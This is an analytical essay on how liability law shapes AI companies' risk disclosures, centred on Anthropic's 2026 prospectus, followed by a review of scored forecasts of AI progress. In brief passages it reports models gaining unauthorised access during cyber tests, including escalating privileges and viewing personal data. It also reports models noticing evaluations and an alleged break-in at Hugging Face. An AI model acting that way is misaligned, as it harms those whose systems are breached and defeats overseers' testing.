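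By the same reasoning, a court is unlikely to hold an AI company liable for saying "we are deeply committed to safety." Saying "before release, we test every model's ability to help make biological weapons" is much riskier, because releasing one untested model would make it false. The second statement gives investors far more information, but a careful lawyer might delete it because of the legal risk.

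The law doesn't always protect vague statements. In 2000 the same appeals court let investors sue the clothing chain AnnTaylor, whose managers had allegedly called its inventory "in good shape" while knowing that much of it was nearly worthless. Adding "we believe" gives a company only partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. A company that says it believes its models are safe could therefore be liable if its own testers had told it the opposite.

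Regulators also punish companies for false claims that people can check. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, fined an investment firm called Global Predictions $175,000, partly for falsely claiming to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC would have had a harder case if the firm had made a vaguer claim, such as being a pioneer in intelligent investing.

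### Warnings specific enough to count

Judges treat warnings almost the opposite way, giving companies more protection when the warnings are specific. The prospectus for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, the document that described the investment to buyers, said the owners believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It didn't, and investors sued. In 1993 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the suit because the same prospectus had explained why the casino might fail, including its unusual size and lack of operating history. The court said warnings had to be substantive and tailored to the forecast in question, so a general remark that investments are risky would not have been enough.

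Congress built on this idea in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a "safe harbour" that protects forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans, from private lawsuits. A company can qualify by labelling the statement as forward-looking and attaching "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. It can also qualify if investors who sue fail to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

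Stock warnings don't reliably count as meaningful. When the medical supplier Baxter was sued after missing its 2002 forecasts, it pointed to the list of risks it had published. A federal appeals court in Chicago refused to dismiss the case in 2004, because Baxter might have left out the risks it knew were most important, and it had kept the same list while its circumstances changed.

The statutory safe harbour doesn't cover an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public. The company can still rely on the older court-made rule on tailored warnings, and on *Omnicare* if it states a forecast as an honest opinion with a fair basis. But it is liable for material errors in its prospectus, even innocent ones. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they show that they took reasonable care. A company preparing an IPO therefore has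 good reason to leave out forecasts and include many warnings.

A company can also be liable for its warnings. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook told investors that its business could suffer if outsiders misused people's data. Investors later sued, alleging that Facebook already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done this. A federal appeals court in California let much of the case proceed in 2023, reasoning that saying something "could" happen may mislead investors when it already has. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dropped the case in 2024 without ruling. Some other courts are more lenient, but a cautious company now writes that something "has happened and may happen again".

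### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its IPO on 26 October 2026. Ortutay reports that 93 of its 335 pages were about risks (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). Mills puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

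Length alone is weak evidence of candour. The same count gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company can also protect itself by warning about everything, which makes it harder for investors to tell which warnings it takes seriously.

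The most quoted sentence in the list of risks in Anthropic's SEC filing begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI systems "could", without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Taken literally, the sentence claims only that people have raised concerns, which was already true. It gives no date or probability for a catastrophe, and it would remain true whether or not one happened.

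Anthropic's leaders have been more exact elsewhere. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk above 10%, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei has also attached a deadline to a warning about what could happen. Ortutay reports that he warned in September that an AI system might be able to seize control of the entire internet, by directing a swarm of agents, in six months to a year.

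His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is closer in tone to the prospectus, since it combines warnings with reassurance. He wants readers to face the risks "squarely and without illusions", but also to avoid "doomerism". Unlike the prospectus, the essay presents both the fears and the hopes as his own. Someone who read the prospectus without knowing of him might think that only a few employees had raised concerns.

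The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI risk, criticized the filing two days later in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He objects that existential risk appears only briefly and "in the passive voice", and that the company mostly treats aligning its models as an ordinary problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot".

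Journalists who compared the document with other companies' filings were struck by how much Anthropic admitted. Mills calls it the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters story about an earlier draft, more cautiously reports that few if any companies had warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. These judgments are compatible with Mowshowitz's, because Anthropic disclosed more than any earlier company had but still less than its chief executive believes.

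### Exact about the past, vague about the future

Other passages in the prospectus are much more specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed somebody's personal information. According to ABC News, the company also wrote that people's attempts to get round its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be" successful. Since the Facebook case, it has been legally risky for a company to say only that such a thing may happen when it already has.

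Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to know whether its models are safe. They may notice when they are being tested, which the company calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The models also write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. These warnings lack probabilities too, but they describe mechanisms that an outside researcher could investigate.

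Anthropic's hopes are much vaguer. It believes that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with more impact than electricity or the internet. It doesn't define "rapidly" or say how anyone would measure the transformation, so investors who were disappointed in 2036 would have little basis for suing over that sentence. It also believes that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy systems. According to the Straits Times, the draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, although the company had recently said that such work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

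So the document largely follows the legal incentives, with vague hopes, detailed accounts of past failures and long lists of what might go wrong. The extinction sentence fits less well, because judges prefer specific warnings and it gives no probability. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, so even a small chance of an enormous loss can be material. But a company that has to mention such a risk doesn't have to say how likely it thinks the loss is.

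Anthropic also had reasons to leave the number out. Under *Omnicare*, it would have had to hold the estimate sincerely and avoid misleading investors about its basis, and nobody has a well-tested method for producing one. A company's directors may also disagree. Most of them have to sign the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, and every director is liable for its contents. A sentence about "concerns" may have been the strongest that everyone at Anthropic would agree to, like the "serious possibility" that Sherman Kent's colleagues agreed on. The wording could reflect either self-protection or honest disagreement.

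### Turning extinction into a business risk

Before the filing appeared, a writer at The State of AI, a small website, predicted that lawyers would translate the danger Hubinger described into regulatory, reputational and legal risks to the company. The prediction was mostly right, though the prospectus also uses the word "existential". Anthropic warns, for example, that its models may improve too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents and "adversely affect our business". The political blogger P.M. Carpenter quotes several such passages in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (2026) and mocks them as "comical understatements".

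The understatement makes sense because a prospectus is meant to help people decide whether to buy shares. An investor who dies in a catastrophe loses everything whether she owned Anthropic's shares or government bonds, so the chance of extinction gives her little financial reason to prefer one to the other. But a lawsuit or a government ban could ruin Anthropic and leave her other investments intact. Anthropic's lawyers were therefore telling investors what they needed to know for that decision, even if everyone else has a more important question.

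Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second document, in addition to a prospectus, about the risks to the public. This would be a better place than a prospectus for probabilities and dates, provided that somebody penalised companies for getting them wrong.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls this a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The shares closed their first day, 19 November, at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026,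 *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Investors could have believed the warning and still bought the shares. Hubinger and Amodei had already published their fears, so the prospectus contained little new information about extinction, and a danger that threatens every investment alike barely affects the price of one share relative to another. The successful sale does not prove that frightening claims work as advertising, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

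The sale does show how much money can depend on the wording. Buyers in an IPO who prove that a prospectus misled them can recover up to the difference between the offer price and what the shares are later worth. If Anthropic's shares fell from the $83 offer price to $60, that would be up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion across the offering, minus any part of the fall the company could show had other causes. While the price stays above $83, buyers have almost nothing to recover.

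Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would help separate Anthropic's habits from the effects of the law. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI submitted a draft to the SEC in June without deciding when to go public. The draft was confidential, so its wording wasn't available to compare. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, allows a rougher comparison. It gave only about 38 pages to risks, but it also sells rockets and internet access, so the shorter list doesn't show that it was hiding anything about its models.

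### California's rule against false reassurance

Securities law protects people who buy shares, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers what AI companies tell anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it forbids developers of the most advanced models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not misrepresent whether they follow it.

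The act replaces the loose term "catastrophic risk" with conditions that a court can check. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
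- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An exception covers statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. It protects an honest mistake, such as a 1% risk estimate that careful staff reached before a disaster. It doesn't protect a company that sincerely believes its model is harmless after ignoring its own test results, because the statement must also be reasonable. The exception should therefore make it less risky for a company to publish honest estimates, particularly if it records how it reached them.

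The penalty is small. Only the state's attorney general can seek it, and it applies only to large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation. By the revenue figure Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Embarrassment and the cost of a lawsuit may deter a company more than the fine.

Vague wording is also the easiest way to avoid violating SB 53. It would be hard to prove that a statement like "we take catastrophic risk seriously" is materially false. Companies write their own frameworks, including the levels of AI ability at which they promise new safeguards, so they can word those promises loosely enough to avoid breaking them. The law does at least require large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot say nothing.

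### When a warning becomes evidence

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California could prove this without showing that OpenAI had ever said anything false, because the allegation is about how OpenAI protected the public.

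OpenAI's words could still matter as evidence. A company that has described a danger in detail can't easily argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. On 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the most powerful abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The statement was useful to customers and governments. It came too late to be evidence of what OpenAI could foresee in July, but lawyers for the victims would quote it if Astra caused a serious incident.

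A specific warning therefore helps a company defend itself against investors who say they didn't know about a danger, but it also helps victims show that the company did. Leaving a known material danger out of a prospectus risks a lawsuit from investors, so a company selling shares is safest if it discloses the danger and adds safeguards to match. A company that isn't selling shares has more reason to keep quiet.

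### Exact warnings and guarded forecasts

Research on other industries suggests that liability makes companies more exact about risks. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) compared risk warnings before and after the SEC made them compulsory in annual reports in 2005. While the warnings were voluntary, companies more likely to be sued disclosed more risks, revised them more from year to year and used more readable language. Once every company had to publish them, the others largely caught up.

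Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied technology and drug companies before and after the 1995 act in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001). Companies published more forecasts of their sales and earnings after the safe harbour reduced the risk of lawsuits, and the increase was larger among those most likely to be sued. Fear of liability had apparently kept some of them quiet. But the forecasts were about the next year's business, which managers understand much better than the chance of an AI catastrophe, so ignorance may still explain much of companies' silence about extinction risk.

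Anthropic's first annual report will soon offer a small test of whether liability helped keep dates and probabilities out of its prospectus. Now that the IPO is over, the safe harbour can cover forecasts in the company's later reports, while the danger from advanced AI remains as hard to estimate as it was in October. If the annual report puts dates and probabilities on the company's expectations, liability was probably one reason the prospectus didn't. If it repeats the sentence about "concerns", disagreement or real uncertainty becomes a somewhat better explanation, although lawyers also like to reuse wording that has caused no trouble.

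## How scored expert forecasts of AI progress have fared

Experts who join a forecasting tournament risk only a bad score, while a company that publishes a bad forecast may face a lawsuit. Usually nobody outside the tournament learns which expert got which score. This makes tournaments a good way to test whether experts can say anything precise about the future of AI. Several hundred experts have now tried, and the answers to many of their questions are known.

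### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts, including 32 experts on AI. They forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute also wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

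One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The superforecasters' Brier score for that result is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835. The worst possible score is 1. If no AI system had won gold by then, the two groups would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007. The gap between their actual scores looks small, although the experts considered the result almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

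These scores are a little unfair because they cover only the forecasts for 2025, the year of the medal. Both groups were right that no AI system would win gold by the end of 2023 or 2024, and the probabilities they gave for those years can't have been higher than for 2025. Averaging over the three years gives the superforecasters a score of about 0.32 and the experts about 0.28, both still worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

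Language models also did better than most participants expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Result | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
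| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Because a test score is a matter of degree, the first three rows presumably give the chance of a result at least as high as the real one. A quarter of all results should fall in the top quarter of a well-calibrated forecaster's range, so the experts' figures on these tests count only slightly against them. The superforecasters' figures are harder to put down to bad luck. But the four results aren't independent, since all of them depended on how quickly language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that in 2022 was likely to miss all four.

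### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

People who work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, which could explain why experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters even if they didn't understand AI better. In climate technology, experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. Experts thought a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024 and superforecasters thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the amount actually captured, and the superforecasters' was 32 times.

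Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who knows nothing about the subject will do well on such questions by always predicting "no change". The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to who would notice a sudden change, which is what most people want from a forecast about AI.

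Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend. Combining forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01. These average 0.41, while their midpoint of 50% scores 0.25. Combining forecasts achieves little when everyone is wrong in the same direction, as most participants were about AI. If the two forecasters had said 10% and 30%, their scores would have averaged 0.65 and the midpoint would have scored 0.64.

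The tournament also did not show whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so people who worried about extinction were about as accurate on short-run questions as people who dismissed it.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming Bostrom as the judge makes the question resolvable, but it also makes the answer depend partly on him.

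### A panel that answers every month

The tournament recorded what people thought in a single year. In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people about once a month and will continue for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". Their co-author Arvind Narayanan rejects estimates of extinction risk as a guide to policy but accepts forecasts of AI milestones.

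In its first three rounds, the panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Each round has five or six questions with written resolution criteria, and forecasts of quantities usually include a range as well as a median. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, plus accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each round, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The researchers still had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because too many people had misread it.

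The experts gave numbers and showed how unsure they were. The median forecast for the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030 was 18%, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Across all questions of this kind, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. An unsure expert can give a wide range, so uncertainty is a poor reason to say only that AI "could" change work, at least for questions like these.

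The panel also answers questions about catastrophes and about slow and rapid scenarios for AI, one of which has led to a dispute over its wording.

### The panel's forecasts by late 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In the summer of 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI system to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. The best score reached 94% in September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

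Forecasts about programming went out of date even faster. In a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the round closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. Ability therefore improved less than the score did, but the experts had been asked to forecast the score, which reached their median forecast for 2030 within a few weeks.

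In the April and May 2026 round, participants forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. The best figure when the round opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

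By now all three medians are almost certainly too low. Faisal reports that the latest models can finish tasks that take about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace from May, it would have reached about 10.6 hours by 20 November. A second rough estimate, about 7.3 hours, comes from treating the working week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours and dividing it by 5.5, the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons. Both estimates are at least twice the panel's medians. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours around 2030, and the median superforecaster around 2028, so those dates look late as well.

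The exact size of the miss depends on which of METR's task sets the institute uses to settle the question. But the panel's forecasts fall within a range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying the length by a given factor adds roughly the same amount of difficulty for AI.

The panel also forecast when AI would beat a group of superforecasters from 2024 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling the superforecasters "bullish", since many of them thought an early win would mean little. They argued that the test has many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data, and that some system will eventually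 pass by luck if the institute tests enough of them. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objections are reasonable.

In July the institute announced that AI systems had probably drawn level. De Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and says he has changed his mind. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters. The question may still be open, since drawing level isn't the same as winning, but AI has come close about two years earlier than even the superforecasters predicted.

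The panelists have also raised their expectations slightly, the superforecasters more than the experts. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is now 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

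### A famous problem, due in 2054

AI researchers answered surveys about the future of their field long before LEAP, generally without any reward for accuracy. In one survey, about six years before ChatGPT, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews their forecasts and concludes that they were about right overall. Their later forecasts have been less accurate, especially in mathematics.

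In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered another survey in the same series. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

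If the solution holds up, the researchers' median of 2054 was 28 years too late. But a median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026. It means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before 2054 as after it. If she thinks the chance is the same each year until the event happens, she gives it a 4.5% chance of happening in the first two years. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.91, which is very bad, though no worse than the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad.

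LEAP's experts did better. In August and September 2025, 277 of them answered a round on AI and science. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the institute accepts the Navier–Stokes result, that forecast will score 0.16. But the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Their question was also easier, since substantial help to a human mathematician would have been enough, and they answered it just after the Olympiad results.

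A few people outside these panels had predicted rapid progress. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called his forecast "pure fantasy". Neither appears to have given a probability. Schmidt turned out to be right, but one success can't show whether he had good reasons or was just optimistic by temperament. Marcus can still say that he objected to how confident the claim was.

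### Benjamin Todd's comparison

Todd concludes that almost everybody underestimated AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

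He includes his own record. In August 2025 he joined LEAP and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026. AI passed that before the end of 2025. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". His estimate of 6 hours for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 looks much better than the panel's. His median revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic. The panel's superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the two companies had exceeded by July.

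Todd lists five LEAP forecasts and counts three as inside his range and two as much too slow. LEAP normally asks for the 25th and 75th percentiles, and if forecasters are well calibrated, half of all outcomes should fall between them. Three out of five is close to that, although two of the three can't be settled until the end of the year.

His explanation of his errors is more useful than the tally. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra did much the same when she predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case the recent acceleration continued. In both cases the faster trend held. Continuing the trend gave better forecasts than the experts did in the 2022 tournament,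 but a forecaster using that rule still has to choose which trend to continue.

Todd also misread low scores on new, hard tests, where a doubling from 2% to 4% looks trivial. He now thinks of it as the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds two points for each such step would expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

Todd assessed his own work and chose which forecasts to discuss. LEAP had asked several dozen questions by October, and he reports on the few he found most telling. He has also argued publicly since March 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, so the conclusion that others underestimated progress supports his position. Still, he can't have invented the pattern, because the institute wrote the LEAP questions in advance and its own reports describe the same underestimates. Forecasters in an earlier tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress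 on benchmarks, according to a researcher giving personal views on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since helped to fund LEAP. AI has yet to have a large effect on total economic output or employment, and Todd agrees with most forecasters about this.

His praise for company leaders depends most on which questions are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI, and by September it had marked one of five settled forecasts as correct. The correct forecast was the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about AI replacing radiologists, Dario Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's about AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce that year.

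The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. If a leader promises something in six months and delivers it in twelve, the ledger records a failure because he missed his deadline, while Todd considers him only slightly too optimistic. The ledger's standard suits investors who relied on the date, but Todd's is more useful to a government deciding whether to prepare.

### The Sage survey

Sage, which runs the website AI Digest, holds a yearly forecasting survey that attracts many people who expect AI to transform the world soon. The first survey, about 2025, had 421 respondents, mostly early in their careers. Half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. People with these views might be expected not to underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well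 did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how accurate their forecasts were.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
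| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, so the two errors roughly cancelled.

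Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About a third did, and on average across the seven measures, 77% of their ranges contained it. They were therefore well calibrated overall, but they were overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of ranges contained the result. Respondents who expected human-level AI to arrive early were not significantly more or less accurate on the technical tests than the others, which fits the tournament's finding that short-run scores don't show whose long-run views are right.

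The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for computer security, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A question that depends on a company's own rules can become impossible to score if the company changes them. This happened to a fourth question, about persuasion, when OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

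### One forecaster's report on herself

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 and published an account of her mistakes in January 2026. She had been slightly too optimistic about most of the technical tests, and she says she "completely bombed" the question on revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion. She had multiplied the starting figure that Sage supplied by her guess at the growth rate. A friend told her that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, well above Sage's. The same growth from there gives about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

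She then made a new set of predictions for the end of 2026, which show how specific someone worried about AI can be. They include five tasks she thought AI would manage, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five she thought it would not, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80% sure of each, so she expected to get one in each group wrong. The second group included writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would accept. Given this autumn's results, that is probably the one she got wrong in that group.

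Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and still keep at least three-quarters of its pace of progress. She gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control, in which nobody controls the AI systems and even the US military could not stop them. She explained that some people treat anyone who worries about AI as committed to predicting immediate doom, so she wanted to put on record that probably nothing too crazy would happen that year. If 2026 ends quietly, critics can't fairly count that as a failed prediction of hers, so her precision will have protected her reputation.

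### Who accepts a score

Most of the experts the institute wanted for LEAP never took part. Of the 1,640 people from industry on its full list of candidates, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey. The share was about 8.5% for both computer scientists and economists, and 11% for policy specialists. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues found that giving the under-represented groups more weight didn't change the main results. But weighting only makes the lab staff who answered count for more, so it can't correct for any difference between their views and those of colleagues who didn't answer.

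We would expect the low figure for industry if company staff had the most to lose from precise claims. It is only weak evidence of this, because they may also be busier, bound by confidentiality or less interested in the $167 payment for a survey.

The panel includes 12 people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, so some prominent figures accept scoring. However, the institute's reports give only medians and quartiles for whole groups and quote panelists' reasoning without names, so the public would not know if a famous panelist were badly wrong every month. Sage's survey has a leaderboard, and Cotra and Todd published their own numbers, but this was voluntary. To compare the panel with the heads of AI companies, Murphy and colleagues had to rely on statements by people such as Altman and Amodei in essays and interviews. Those statements included few probabilities,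 and no one had agreed in advance how to judge them.

Bad scores don't seem to have hurt forecasters much. Superforecasters did worst on the Olympiad, but the institute still gave them 60 places on its next panel, and Good Judgment still sells their forecasts. Cotra had joined METR by March 2026. A good score can help a little, since Epoch AI mentions her third place as a credential. However, forecasters who admit their errors may be unusually secure, and anyone whose career suffered would be less likely to write about it.

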